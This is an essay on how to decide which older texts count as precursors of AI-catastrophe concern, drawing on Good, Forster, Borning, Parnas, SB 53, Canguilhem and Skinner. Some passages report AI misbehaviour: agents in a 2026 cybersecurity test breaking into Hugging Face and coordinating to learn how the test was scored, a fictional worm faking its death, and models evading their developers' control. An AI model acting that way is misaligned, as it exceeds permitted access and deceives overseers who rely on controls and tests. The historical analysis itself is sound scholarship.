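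Good's attitude to largely the same prediction varied. He opened his 1965 paper by claiming that human survival depended on the machine. In 1970 he warned of a takeover, but he also wrote that a world of unconscious machines with no people left would be preferable to societies where most people had lived in misery. Barrat counted Good among the optimists until one of Good's friends gave Barrat a biographical note from 1998. In it, Good wrote in the third person that he now suspected "survival" in his 1965 opening sentence should be replaced by "extinction". He thought international competition made it impossible to stop the machines from taking over, and compared people to lemmings.

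Rule 3 admits texts by enthusiasts as well as worriers because both can make the same claim about machine intelligence. Bill Joy's alarm came partly from Hans Moravec, who wasn't alarmed himself. A history that left out the enthusiasts would lose some of the arguments that made other people worry. A compiler can include them and record each author's attitude separately, as long as nobody uses the total as a count of people who were afraid.

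If the rule required concern, Vinge's essay would still pass. He wrote of his "rampant technological optimism", but said he would sometimes be more comfortable watching the events he predicted from a distance of a thousand years. Good's 1965 paper would be a doubtful case, and Moravec would be excluded, so nothing in the test set between Fredkin's 1979 interview and Vinge's 1993 essay would pass.

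## Rule 4: the harm threatens civilization

Between Fredkin's 1979 interview and Vinge's 1993 essay, Moravec's *Mind Children* is the only text in the test set that passes the intelligence rule. Other writing about computers and catastrophe in those years was mostly about computers that might fail. Those texts can pass the harm rule, which requires only that the harm could reach civilization or the species, whatever kind of machine causes it.

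### Why the scale of harm might be the defining feature

People worry about AI catastrophe because of what they could lose. A nuclear war started by a faulty message would kill as many people as one planned by a machine. How the war starts matters to engineers who want to prevent it, but supporters of the harm rule can argue that it matters less to a historian who wants to know when people first feared that machines could end civilization.

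The rule also avoids the objection that the intelligence rule favours writers who happened to share the later field's theory. Nobody writing in 1909 or 1960 could have known which route to catastrophe later researchers would find most convincing.

In *Existential Risks* (2002), Bostrom gave another reason to be wary of selecting texts by mechanism. He suspected that people judge which futures are realistic partly from films and novels, and so overestimate the likelihood of those that make good stories. He asked when anyone had last seen a film in which humanity suddenly goes extinct, without warning or a successor. Because a robot revolt makes a better story than a badly designed message format, a historian who looks only for rebellious machines may be selecting texts for their drama.

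The rule still needs to limit what causes the harm, or it would admit books about asteroid impacts. California's 2025 AI safety law, SB 53, covers harm to which an AI model would "materially contribute", and the same standard can be applied to older machines. A text qualifies if something a machine does or fails to do is a substantial cause of the catastrophe.

A text can meet this rule even if the catastrophe it describes is physically impossible. Some people on the Manhattan Project worried that the first atomic bomb would ignite the atmosphere. Physicists now know this could not have happened, but Bostrom counts it as an existential risk at the time because people have to act on what they know. An old story about an implausible machine can likewise express a fear of catastrophe.

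### How much harm is enough

Bostrom classifies risks by scope (how many people they affect) and intensity (how badly). Existential risks are global in scope and terminal in intensity, with an outcome that would "either annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". This excludes most of what people call catastrophes, including Chernobyl, the Bhopal chemical leak, AIDS, both world wars and a hypothetical nuclear exchange between India and Pakistan, because none of them would permanently limit what humanity could become.

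The 2008 book *Global Catastrophic Risks* has a lower threshold, which its editors saw no need to define precisely. According to the book's page on the Future of Humanity Institute's *Global Catastrophic Risks* site, 10,000 deaths or $10 billion of damage would not be enough, but 10 million deaths or $10 trillion of damage would be. Baum's (2009) review of the book took the upper figures as the definition, and TERRA's assessors also used about 10 million deaths. The scholarly review *Extinction of the human species* still finds that global catastrophic risks "lack a single crisp definition".

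SB 53, which became law on 29 September 2025, requires far less harm. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a developer's most advanced models will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have done one of three things:

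- given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carried out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evaded the control of its developer or user

The number of people was easy to change. An earlier version of the bill, analysed by a California State Assembly committee, set it at more than 100.

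Charles Perrow, a sociologist of industrial accidents, studied harm on a similar scale. In a passage quoted in *Book Review*, an assessment of his *Normal Accidents* (1984), he limits his subject to enterprises that could kill hundreds of people at once, or shorten or cripple the lives of thousands or millions more. He left out the main harms of burning fossil fuels because they are diffuse and happen by design.

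| Definition | Harm required | Limit on the cause | Permanent loss of control without deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom 2002 | extinction, or a permanent and drastic loss of potential | none | counts if the lost potential is great enough |
| *Global Catastrophic Risks* 2008 | more than 10,000 deaths or $10 billion, and at most 10 million deaths or $10 trillion | none | not covered by either figure |
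| Perrow 1984 | hundreds of deaths at one blow, or harm to thousands or millions | accidents only | does not count |
| SB 53, 2025 | more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage | three kinds of conduct by an advanced AI model | does not count |

California's figure is too low for this rule, because an accident that kills 51 people does not threaten civilization. A lower figure suits the law, which aims to make companies assess and report dangers while they are still manageable. The choice between the 2008 book's upper figure and Bostrom's definition makes little difference, because most of the test set describes either local accidents or the possible ruin of humanity, with very little in between.

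Nuclear war is the main case where the two standards might give different results. It would easily kill 10 million people, and Bostrom treated an all-out war as an existential risk, whether it began deliberately or by accident, because nobody could be sure that it wouldn't destroy humanity. Texts about accidental nuclear war therefore meet both standards.

### Permanent loss of control without deaths

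Butler's machines keep people much as people keep horses and dogs, and Williamson's humanoids keep people safe, comfortable and powerless. Neither catastrophe involves mass death, so these texts meet this rule only if a civilization can be lost while everyone in it is alive.

Bostrom's scheme suggests that a harm can threaten civilization even if people survive it. His examples of terminal outcomes include a life sentence for one person and permanent enslavement for a whole people. The same fate for all of humanity would be an existential disaster. In what he calls a "crunch", human life continues but can never develop further. In a "shriek", humanity or its successors do develop, but achieve only a narrow part of what would have been desirable. One of his examples of a shriek is a badly programmed superintelligence that takes over and carries out the faulty goals it was given.

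Bostrom acknowledged that nobody can identify a shriek without deciding what is desirable. This makes Butler's letter hard to classify, because it predicts that the machines will probably treat people kindly. A reader who thinks people kept as contented pets have lost nothing important would not call that future a disaster. Most people would probably disagree, but that would also be a moral judgement.

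Definitions based on deaths and damage leave such cases out, so they don't require that judgement. Under SB 53, a model that evades its developer's control creates a catastrophic risk only if deaths, injuries or property damage could follow. The law separately requires developers to report "critical safety incidents", but loss of control counts as one only if it causes death or bodily injury.

The strict reading of the harm rule should require death or collapse on the scale of a civilization, and the lenient reading should also accept permanent loss of human control. Butler's and Williamson's texts pass only on the lenient reading, as does Turing's 1951 prediction that machines would take control. The lenient reading seems better for most purposes, because permanent captivity threatens a civilization even if its people are well cared for.

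Moravec's *Mind Children* is a harder case, but it passes because the harm rule as worded also covers harm to the human species. Under Bostrom's definition, the handover to machines that Moravec expected may not be an existential disaster, because intelligent life that originated on Earth would survive and might flourish.

### Collapse through dependence

In *The Machine Stops*, Forster (1909) imagined a future in which people live alone in small underground cells and a worldwide Machine meets all their needs. Hardly anyone can still live on the surface. People communicate through screens, distrust first-hand experience, and have begun to worship the Machine, forgetting that humans built it.

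The story's hero, Kuno, tells his mother that the Machine is stopping. In the passage reprinted in HiLobrow's *The Machine Stops* (2015), she laughs at him and repeats the remark to a friend, who says the phrase means nothing to her. Both women have noticed a problem with the music, and when the mother complained, the authorities referred her to the Committee of the Mending Apparatus.

The collapse is gradual. People resent each new defect, then get used to it, so no single fault alarms them enough to act. The equipment that repairs the Machine also needs repair. Nobody can take over, because each worker knows only one part of the Machine and nobody understands the whole. Weizenbaum described large computer programs in much the same way 67 years later. When the Machine stops, the people who depend on it die, though Kuno says that others are living on the surface.

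Forster's "The Machine Stops" passes the strict reading of the harm rule because a worldwide civilization ends, even though the species survives. Its catastrophe is much more explicit than anything in Butler's letter, so the story would have been an obvious addition to the four published histories if their compilers had applied this rule.

### How small faults could start a nuclear war

In *Normal Accidents*, Perrow used the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power plant to develop a theory of why complicated systems fail. Much of the reactor core melted, and the plant came close to a disastrous release of radioactivity. Perrow attributed such accidents to two properties of a system. One is interactive complexity, meaning that small failures can combine in ways the designers didn't foresee and the operators can't see at the time. The other is tight coupling, meaning that each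 failure sets off the next before anyone can intervene.

Perrow called accidents in systems with both properties "normal", meaning that they are bound to happen eventually. He concluded that trying harder would not be enough to prevent them. According to the publisher's summary of the book's later edition, Perrow argued that precautions can create new kinds of accident by making a system more complex. For example, tests of a new safety system at Chernobyl helped cause the meltdown.

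Borning applied this view to the command and control of nuclear weapons. He reported four cases in which people or machines had mistaken harmless events for signs of an attack:

| Date | What people or machines reported | What had happened |
|---|---|---|
| November 1956 | unidentified jets over Turkey, Soviet fighters and a downed British bomber over Syria, a Soviet fleet on the move | a flock of swans, an escort for Syria's president, a mechanical failure, a scheduled exercise |
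| October 1960 | a massive missile attack, with 99.9% certainty | a radar in Greenland had detected the rising moon |
| November 1979 | a missile attack | somebody had connected a computer running a test tape to the live warning system |
| June 1980 | changing numbers of missiles, on two separate days | a chip had failed in a communications computer |

The 1980 alerts show how a trivial fault could spread. To test its communication links, the computer constantly sent filler messages in the same format as a real warning, with a zero for the number of missiles. When the chip failed, random digits began to replace the zero. The designers had left out the standard checks that would have caught the error. On 3 June, about 100 bomber crews received orders to start their engines, and a command aircraft took off in Hawaii. Officers cancelled the alert after three minutes and 12 seconds. The National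 Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* puts the price of the chip at 46 cents and reports a third event around the same time, whose details are still classified.

Borning did not think the 1979 or 1980 alerts had brought the United States close to launching its missiles. Officers had enough time to notice that the computers were wrong, and procedures called for confirmation from independent sensors. He was more worried about a similar error during a crisis, when officers would be less willing to dismiss a warning. Each side might also see the other preparing its forces and respond by preparing its own. He argued that in tense periods the American and Soviet forces became more tightly coupled and behaved like a single system.

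Borning thought this would become much more dangerous if either country adopted launch-on-warning, a policy of firing missiles before the enemy's warheads have landed. The physicist Richard Garwin had proposed a limited version and calculated the chance that random signals would imitate a launch code. He found that even if 1,000 random signals arrived every minute, accidental firings would shorten the average human life by less than a tenth of a second. Borning accepted the arithmetic but called it misleading because it ignored everything else that could go wrong. For example, Garwin's scheme would have relied on one kind of sensor instead of two.

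Borning concluded that the greatest nuclear danger came from a combination of events, such as an international crisis, mutually reinforcing alerts, bad design and human error, and that an isolated computer error was probably not a primary cause. His paper still passes the harm rule on the strict reading, because computers contribute to the catastrophe in at least two ways, through bad design and through failure.

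### Software that nobody could test

In 1983 President Reagan called for a defence that would make nuclear missiles "impotent and obsolete". The resulting programme, the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), appointed a panel to study the computing it would need. The computer scientist David Parnas resigned from the panel in June 1985 and submitted eight short essays explaining why nobody could trust the software.

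*Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* (Parnas, 1985) starts from a difference between software and older kinds of engineering. In a bridge or an amplifier, a small change in conditions usually produces a small change in behaviour, so engineers can test a few points and reason about the rest. A program can behave entirely differently after a tiny change in its input, and it has far too many possible states to test them all. Programmers make software reliable mostly by trial and error, releasing it once new faults turn up slowly enough and correcting the rest in use.

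None of this would work for SDI. The programmers would not know what the enemy's missiles and decoys looked like, and the enemy could change them on the day of an attack. Nobody could test the system realistically before a war, and a war would be too short to correct the program. Nobody could prove the program correct mathematically either, because there was no trustworthy specification to check it against. Parnas wrote that he could not do the job even with all the resources he wanted.

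In his essay on AI, he rejected the hope that AI would help SDI. He distinguished two meanings of the term. The first was the use of computers for problems that had previously required human intelligence. He had seen excellent work of this kind but found nothing in it that would solve SDI's problems. The second was a method in which programmers ask experts for their rules of thumb and encode them. He considered this method dangerous because the experts' rules turned out to be inconsistent and incomplete, and programmers kept adding new ones whenever a case went wrong, which produced a program that people understood poorly and whose behaviour they could not predict.

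Parnas is a borderline case under the harm rule and passes only on the lenient reading. Michael Gordon's report for the *New York Times*, *Scientist Assails 'Star Wars' Plan* (1985), describes him telling a congressional committee that the country could never be confident the software would work. But a failed defence would leave the country about as exposed as it already was. Parnas's essays deliberately avoid politics, so the reader has to infer that a government might take a risk because it believes its defence will work. Borning stated this danger explicitly, and also warned that a false alarm might activate the defence and set off further alerts.

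These writers on computers and nuclear war had links to one another, and some wrote about AI as well as unreliable software. Jacky's *Against artificial intelligence in weapons* collects his articles from 1985 to 1987, including one for *The Atlantic* that explained both subjects to general readers. Borning cited Parnas and thanked him and Jacky for their help. Borning's paper discusses a Pentagon programme to develop AI for vehicles, pilots and battle management, and ends with the prospect of battles, possibly nuclear ones, that computers would largely have to control.

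### Failures below the threshold

*An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) examines a computer-controlled radiation therapy machine that gave six cancer patients massive overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987. Several of them died. Earlier models had hardware devices that would have stopped the beam, but the manufacturer relied on software in the Therac-25. One fault appeared only when an operator corrected the treatment settings quickly, so engineers had trouble reproducing it. Leveson and Turner concluded that fixing individual bugs would not make such a system safe, because its designers and managers had placed too much confidence in the software.

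"An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents" fails the harm rule on both readings. The accidents injured six patients, one at a time, which would not meet even California's threshold. "Ironies of Automation" also fails, because Bainbridge wrote about keeping a plant under control. "Normal Accidents" passes on the lenient reading. Most of Perrow's cases are industrial accidents, but he also discussed nuclear weapons, which he thought people should abandon.

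Without a threshold, every report in the *RISKS Digest* could count as a precursor. The digest began in August 1985 as an online forum where people reported harm from computers. The Association for Computing Machinery sponsored it, and the computer scientist Peter Neumann moderated it. By 2008 it had thousands of reports, ranging from billing mistakes to aircraft accidents. If they all counted, the longest gap after 1985 would be days or weeks, and the 24 texts in the test set would hardly affect the total.

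That record would look continuous because the category would cover almost any complaint about a computer, which is the problem Sartori warned about. But excluding the whole forum would be wrong. The Association's magazine reprinted Parnas's essays as part of the forum's work, and those essays pass the harm rule on the lenient reading, so a historian has to judge the reports one by one.

### Whether unreliable automation belongs in the record

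Historians who want to include this literature can find support in recent work on AI safety. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) applies lessons from Leveson's research to AI. It argues that model design alone cannot make an AI system safe, because safety depends on how the technology, its users and the institutions around them work together. *AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025) reviews mainly peer-reviewed research on AI safety and finds a great deal of work on practical problems with current systems. It describes this work as an extension of older research on the safety of technology. If safety engineering is now part of AI safety, there is a case for including its earlier texts in the field's history.

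Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue in *What Is AI Safety? What Do We Want It to Be?* that research belongs to AI safety if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems, a view they call the safety conception. This supports including accidents and malfunctions, but it gives the harm rule only limited support. They object to defining the field by catastrophe, so they would also object to a threshold of harm. They also resist treating AI safety as a branch of safety engineering. Their definition covers only harm from AI systems, and the Therac-25 and the missile-warning computers were not AI systems.

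Kasirzadeh's *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2025) contrasts a decisive catastrophe, such as a takeover by a superintelligent system, with one in which many smaller harms gradually weaken society until a further shock brings it down. Forster's story has much the same structure, with tolerable defects adding up to a collapse. But if small harms can add up, almost any of them might count as part of a catastrophe, and the threshold would exclude nothing. A sensible precaution is to require the text itself to describe how the harms add up. Forster does this, but Leveson and Turner don't.

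The main argument against including unreliable automation, which also underlies the agency rule, is that a malfunction doesn't resist correction. Malfunctions therefore need different remedies from machines that do resist. The American warning system relied on both satellites and radar because two independent systems are very unlikely to give the same false alarm by chance. That protects against malfunctions, but a machine whose goal was to convince people of an attack could try to deceive both systems. Borning teaches readers a good deal about backup systems, but almost nothing about how to deal with a machine that works against them.

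This is a good reason to keep the agency rule separate, but malfunctions are harder to correct than it implies. Borning quoted an estimate that 20% to 50% of software fixes introduce a new error. One such fix created a 1 in 67 chance that the space shuttle's computers would start out of step, which delayed the first launch. Backups can also fail together. In 1975 a fire in one cable tray at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant disabled many safety systems that were supposed to back each other up.

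Borning also described a problem with unreliable automation that recurs in the later literature. He thought the hardest part of building a complex system was specifying what it should do. A mathematical proof can show that a program matches its specification, but not that the specification meets the "perhaps unarticulated desires of the user". The radar that detected the moon did what its designers had specified, but they had not accounted for the moon. The machines that Wiener and Yudkowsky warned about are much more capable than a radar, but they go wrong for a similar reason.

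Recent events have made malfunction and agency harder to separate. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that large numbers of supposedly isolated agents had coordinated with each other, apparently to understand how the test was scored. An engineer could reasonably call this a malfunction, because the isolation failed and the agents did something nobody had asked for. But the agents also found their own way around an obstacle, which is the practical test for choice of means. California's legislature had already combined the two ideas when it listed loss of control among the dangers from "malicious uses and malfunctions". The older texts are easier to classify, because the warning computers and the Therac-25 could not look for another route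 when somebody blocked the first.

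## Counting only texts that later writers used, or no precursors at all

Under the first four rules, a historian classifies a text by its contents, checking whether what Butler or Borning wrote meets a condition. Some scholars think this procedure is flawed however good the condition is, because it compares old texts with a concern their authors may never have had. Under the transmission rule, the historian avoids this comparison by finding out who read whom.

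### Canguilhem and the precursor virus

Georges Canguilhem, a French philosopher who wrote mainly on the history of biology and medicine, attacked what he called "the precursor virus" in *A Vital Rationalist* (1994), crediting the phrase to J. T. Clark. He objected that calling someone a precursor, in the usual sense of a person who went part of the way along a path that another later finished, assumes that both were on the same path. He argued that the historian creates the precursor by taking a thinker out of his own setting and placing him in a later one, as though concepts had the same meaning in both.

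Canguilhem's best-known example is Aristarchus of Samos, who proposed that the Earth moves round the Sun about 1,800 years before Copernicus. Canguilhem denied that this made Aristarchus a precursor, because a hypothesis that agrees with one part of Copernicus's system is not an early version of that system. Copernicus's system also made "up" and "down" relative and gave the universe different dimensions, and he criticized earlier astronomers for having no rational system at all.

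Canguilhem said he would accept a precursor only if a historian showed that two researchers "sought to answer identical questions for identical reasons", with the same guiding concepts, defined by the same systems. Butler's letter fails this test badly. He was playing with Darwin's theory, then less than four years old, and asked what would follow if machines evolved as animals do, whereas Bostrom asked what a very capable machine would do with a badly chosen goal. Good comes much closer, since he asked in 1959 what happens once a machine can design a better machine, and Yudkowsky was still asking that in 2008. But Good also had a theory of how brains represent meaning, which Yudkowsky didn't take up. If the whole system has to match, this pair fails too, and so would almost any other.

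Canguilhem also described how people choose precursors for their own reasons. In 1858 A. L. Jeitteles, a professor of medicine at Olmütz, argued that George Prochaska, a fellow Czech, was the true founder of the theory of reflexes. The Berlin physiologist Emile Du Bois-Reymond instead credited Descartes, who lived about a century and a half before Prochaska. He relied partly on a passage containing the words "reflected spirits", but Canguilhem pointed out that Descartes used this expression only once, to explain something that isn't strictly a reflex. Canguilhem concluded that Du Bois-Reymond wanted to rebuke a Czech who doubted the superiority of German civilization, and to claim Descartes's authority for a mechanistic view of the body.

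Histories of AI risk can have both weaknesses. They can favor Turing over an engineer who studied radar faults because Turing is a more impressive ancestor, and they can read almost as much into Butler's phrase "self-acting power" as historians read into Descartes's "reflected spirits".

The objection is weaker against a history of worries than against a history of science. A scientific concept gets much of its meaning from the theory around it, but a person can fear depending on machines without having any theory of them. Forster and Borning could share that fear even though they agreed on nothing technical.

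Canguilhem was willing to judge the past by present standards. Chimisso (2003), in *The tribunal of philosophy and its norms*, explains that he practised and defended "normative history", in which the historian adopts a norm and evaluates past doctrines by it. She is critical of how he treated history, but his practice suggests that applying an explicit rule to old texts need not be a mistake, although presenting the texts that pass as stages of a single development would be. Even people who study his argument still use the word "precursor". The abstract of *Georges Canguilhem and Historical Epistemology*, an article on the precursor virus, calls him one of the "main precursors" of a movement in the philosophy of science.

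### Skinner's mythologies

In *Meaning and understanding in the history of ideas*, Quentin Skinner (1969) similarly attacked historians of political thought for writing what he considered mythology, and he named several kinds of it.

The mythology of doctrines comes from expecting every important writer to have had a view on each of the subject's standard topics. Åsard's *Quentin Skinner and His Critics* describes two forms of it. The historian either builds a doctrine out of scattered or incidental remarks, or criticizes a writer for having failed to produce one.

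Skinner's example of the first form is Marsilius of Padua, a medieval writer who made some remarks, taken from Aristotle, about the different roles of a ruler and a sovereign people. Modern scholars debated whether Marsilius had a doctrine of the separation of powers. Skinner traced that doctrine to an interpretation of Roman history that appeared about two centuries after Marsilius died. He criticized scholars on both sides because they had treated Marsilius as a possible contributor to a debate that didn't yet exist.

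In *AI Risk & Opportunity*, Muehlhauser lists two remarks by von Neumann, from 1948 and 1949, under the heading "Precursor idea to intelligence explosion", and says the later one came very close to the idea itself. But von Neumann was working on how an automaton could build another at least as complicated as itself. "Very close" implies that he was trying to reach the idea of an intelligence explosion and fell just short. Skinner objected to this way of talking because "failing presupposes trying".

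The forum question about why nobody wrote *Superintelligence* in the 1950s takes the second form, because it treats a book nobody had thought of writing as something the pioneers left out. Vinge's complaint about Good's 1965 paper is different, because Good had already written about extermination in 1959 and could have returned to the subject.

Prolepsis means speaking of something in the future as if it already existed. In the mythology of prolepsis, as Åsard describes it, the historian looks at a work's later significance instead of what its author was trying to say and do. Muehlhauser's entry for Thomas J. Ryan's novel *The Adolescence of P-1* (1977) shows how easily this happens. He finds Bostrom's "treacherous turn" in the novel, where a computer worm fakes its death so that it can grow in secret. He also writes that the worm develops "convergent instrumental subgoals", meaning aims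 such as self-preservation that are useful for almost any purpose, and cites a paper that Bostrom published 35 years after the novel.

These labels become prolepsis if a reader concludes that Ryan was making a point about instrumental goals. He may only have needed a plot reason for his worm to disappear for a few chapters. Skinner objected similarly to the claim that Locke's theory of signs anticipated Berkeley's metaphysics, since Locke could hardly have intended that.

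Skinner also warned against a mythology of coherence, in which historians turn everything a person wrote into one consistent system. He noted that Locke held authoritarian views at thirty and later abandoned them for liberal ones. A historian who treated "Good's view" as one thing would make the same mistake. In 1965 Good expected the ultraintelligent machine to save humanity, but by 1998 he suspected it would do the opposite.

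Skinner's own method was to recover what an author meant to communicate to the audience of the time. He drew on the philosopher J. L. Austin's point that people do something when they speak, such as warning, informing or joking. The words alone don't always show which. Skinner thought some classic texts might contain many remarks that contemporaries would have recognized at once as jokes. For Butler's letter, this means asking how readers of a New Zealand newspaper in 1863 would have taken a call to destroy every machine. The answer would probably put the letter in a history of Victorian satire and of responses to Darwin.

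Skinner denied that successive writers contribute to any fixed idea. He concluded that nobody can write the history of such an idea, only a history of the people who used certain words and what they were doing with them. John Dunn's *The identity of the history of ideas* (1968) reports a related charge against the whole field, that its protagonists are never human beings but "only reified abstractions". On this view the test set contains 24 answers to many different questions and no precursors.

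### Replies to the sceptics

Skinner left room for a milder position. Åsard notes that it may be legitimate to call Machiavelli a founder of modernity, or Locke a founder of liberalism, as long as nobody claims that they intended this. A historian can therefore say that Good's 1959 report contains the earliest statement of the intelligence explosion by any author in the test set, without claiming that Good meant to found a field. Åsard adds that Skinner later called the 1969 article "avowedly polemical", which is a reason not to treat its most sweeping claims as settled doctrine.

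Francis Oakley's *In praise of prolepsis* (2006) defends prolepsis outright. It proposes judging medieval political ideas by how far they helped to shape Western political thought, a tradition he considers unlike any other. Oakley knew this would attract the charge of mythology, but he argued that historians need some criterion of significance because medieval political thought is hard to get into and the importance of its parts is hard to assess.

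A historian of AI risk could similarly argue that the literature after 2008 exists and that it is reasonable to ask what led to it. But Oakley's criterion is that the earlier ideas *helped shape* the outcome, which is a causal claim that resemblance doesn't establish. His defence applies much better to Good, whom later writers demonstrably used, than to Ryan's worm. It supports the transmission rule more than any of the content rules.

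Blau (2020) gives a reply that does help the content rules. He distinguishes four types of meaning, one of which, "extended meaning", is roughly what a text's ideas imply or presuppose, whether or not the author noticed. He says earlier frameworks had overlooked this type, which philosophers often care about most. Blau argues that even historians often need it, for instance to resolve an ambiguous passage. Von Neumann's remark is an example. To decide whether automata of "higher potentialities" are more intelligent or only more complicated, a historian has to work out what each interpretation would imply, and that requires some of the later theory.

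Blau has since edited *Meaning and Understanding in the History of Ideas and Beyond* (2026), a volume for the fiftieth anniversary of Skinner's essay that its publisher describes as offering "constructive critiques and expansions". One chapter argues for a textualist approach to constitutional and parliamentary debates, two discuss computational methods, and Skinner replies at the end. Tan (2023), in *Texts and Traditions in Chinese and Comparative Philosophy*, considers how the mythologies Skinner criticized might apply to scholars of ancient Chinese texts, which is a precedent for applying them beyond European political theory, including to histories of AI risk.

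The sceptics' case seems strong for the oldest texts and much weaker for the later ones. Butler wrote about Darwin, Forster about dependence on machines, and Čapek about mass production, each for a different audience. Good, Fredkin, Moravec and Vinge all had technical training and wrote within 35 years of each other about what would happen when machines became more intelligent than humans. A reader who doesn't believe in perennial problems could still think that these four were discussing the same problem.

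### What counts as use

*AI Risk & Opportunity* opens by saying that ideas about AI risk grew and mutated as they "passed from mind to mind over the course of many decades". But its timeline mostly gives dates and quotations, which show only that one person wrote after another. The transmission rule requires evidence that ideas passed from the earlier writer to the later one.

Three grades of evidence for influence are common. In a citation, a later writer names the earlier text or its author. An acquaintance is a working relationship or correspondence in which the idea could have come up. A conjecture rests only on similarity and opportunity. Skinner had good reason to distrust conjecture. He described historians who write of "influence" because a newer argument reminds them of an older one, although Hobbes never explicitly discusses Machiavelli and Locke never explicitly discusses Hobbes.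 A demanding test of influence would require that the later writer knew the earlier work and could not have found the idea elsewhere or thought of it independently. Very few claims in intellectual history meet that last condition, so the transmission rule requires only that somebody read or cited the text.

Taken literally, the rule admits too many texts. Muehlhauser is a later writer on AI catastrophe and has read everything on his timeline, so every text on it would pass. So would any text a historian discovered tomorrow. The rule is informative only if it counts citations by people making or answering an argument and excludes those by people compiling a history.

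On the strict reading, a text counts as a precursor only if a later writer cited it in an argument about dangerous machines. On the lenient reading, it also counts if the later writer knew its author or cited another of the author's works, as long as the link concerns machines. A conjectured link is not enough on either reading.

### The chain of citations

| Later text | Earlier writer | Evidence | Grade |
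|---|---|---|---|
| Turing 1951 | Butler | names *Erewhon* when predicting that machines will take control | citation |
| Wiener 1960 | Butler | names him when discussing the dominance of machines | citation |
| Good 1959 and later | Turing | worked with him on codebreaking during the war | acquaintance |
| Jones 1966 | Good | both have an American and a Russian machine join forces | conjecture |
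| Weizenbaum 1976 | Wiener | quotes the 1960 article | citation |
| Borning 1987 | Parnas | cites his essays on missile defence | citation |
| Vinge 1993 | Good | quotes the 1965 paper | citation |
| Yudkowsky 2008 | Good, Vinge | cites the 1965 paper and the 1993 essay | citation |
| Bostrom 2014 | Good, Vinge | cites the same two works | citation |

The line of influence from Good through Vinge to Yudkowsky and Bostrom is the best documented. Each of the later writers names Good's 1965 paper and uses it to explain why machines might become superhuman quickly. Lukasiewicz also belongs in this line because he repeated Good's opening claim in 1974.

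Turing sent his audience to Butler's novel *Erewhon*, not to the 1863 letter behind it, which is the text in the test set. The letter therefore passes on the lenient reading, but a strict historian would have to replace it with the novel and start the record nine years later. Moravec's case is similar. Joy took the argument about superior competitors from Moravec's later book *Robot*, and Vinge cited *Mind Children* for the steady improvement of computer hardware, which isn't a danger in itself.

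The chain from Butler to Good depends on Good's acquaintance with Turing. Good worked under Turing as a statistician at Bletchley Park, Britain's wartime codebreaking centre, where they discussed chess-playing machines, so he very likely knew that Turing took machine intelligence seriously. But Turing gave his talk about machines taking control in 1951, after their wartime work had ended. Their acquaintance is documented, but it doesn't show that Good had heard or read the talk when he wrote about extermination in 1959, so the claim that he got the idea from Turing is conjecture.

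Jones's case is weaker still. He might have taken the merger in *Colossus* from Good's 1962 essay, but he might equally have thought of it himself by considering how the computers of two superpowers armed with missiles would communicate.

Writers on unreliable automation also drew on one another, as Borning did on Parnas, but that line of citation doesn't lead to Vinge or Yudkowsky. Weizenbaum's book about programs nobody understands comes closest to connecting the two groups, because it quotes an article by Wiener that later researchers on AI catastrophe also cite.

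Canguilhem would not have accepted even the best of these links as proof of a precursor. He said that Aristarchus was no precursor of Copernicus "even if Copernicus invoked his authority". His caution seems right for Turing's reference to *Erewhon*, which is one clause at the end of a talk. It shows that Turing knew the book and expected his listeners to know it, but not that he shared Butler's worry. Vinge's use of Good is stronger evidence of a shared concern, because he quotes the argument at length and builds on it. The transmission rule can establish that a later writer knew an earlier one's work, but judging whether they meant the same thing still requires comparing the content.

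### Posner, who arrived on his own

Posner's *Catastrophe* (2004) passes the lenient reading of the intelligence rule, and the harm it considers is large enough to pass the harm rule. In a 2013 post, the institute Yudkowsky helped to found, by then called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), judged the book's discussion of superintelligent machines to be independent of Bostrom's and Yudkowsky's work.

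The transmission rule concerns who later read a text, so a text written independently of earlier work can still satisfy it. Posner was known in the later field. He wrote the public policy chapter for *Global Catastrophic Risks* in 2008, so its editors must have valued his work on catastrophe. But that chapter is about how governments should deal with unlikely disasters. His pages on machines don't appear to have shaped anyone's later argument about AI, and the MIRI post discussed them as a historical curiosity. He therefore fails the transmission rule on both readings.

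If a judge with no connection to the field came to take superintelligent machines seriously by himself, that is better evidence that outsiders can see the danger than another paper by somebody who had read Good. The transmission rule excludes such cases, which are the ones that would answer Muehlhauser's question about how often people reach these conclusions independently.

### The missing mailing list

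Any chain of published citations has a gap in the 1990s. According to *AI Risk & Opportunity*, the extropians mailing list hosted hundreds of discussions in which people proposed important new ideas. Bostrom, Yudkowsky and the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, among others, later developed some of these ideas in public. If so, discussions that few outsiders could read fill part of the apparent gap between Vinge in 1993 and Yudkowsky in 2001.

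Muehlhauser wrote that the early archive couldn't be made public without permission from everyone involved, which he called nearly impossible to get. He uploaded the posts he could find from 1998 onward. A commenter who copied his upload to another site found that it also contained posts from 1996 and 1997, and asked why those were supposed to be private. Muehlhauser replied that he had probably got the year wrong, so the gap may be a few years shorter than he first said. The commenter also noticed that the original site was set to keep search engines from indexing its pages, which made even the public posts hard to find.

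Under the transmission rule, the mailing list raises more doubt about who deserves credit for an idea than about who belongs in the record. Nobody disputes that Bostrom and Yudkowsky belong there, but a historian can't tell whether an idea in their early papers was their own, came from Good or Vinge, or came from a subscriber who never published it anywhere else.

### Missing citations and favoured ancestors

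The years when the list was private also illustrate the obvious objection to the rule, that a missing citation doesn't prove a lack of influence. People pick up ideas from conversations and films, and novelists don't cite their sources. Millions of people have seen *The Terminator*, and some later researchers who deliberately avoided mentioning it must have had it in mind.

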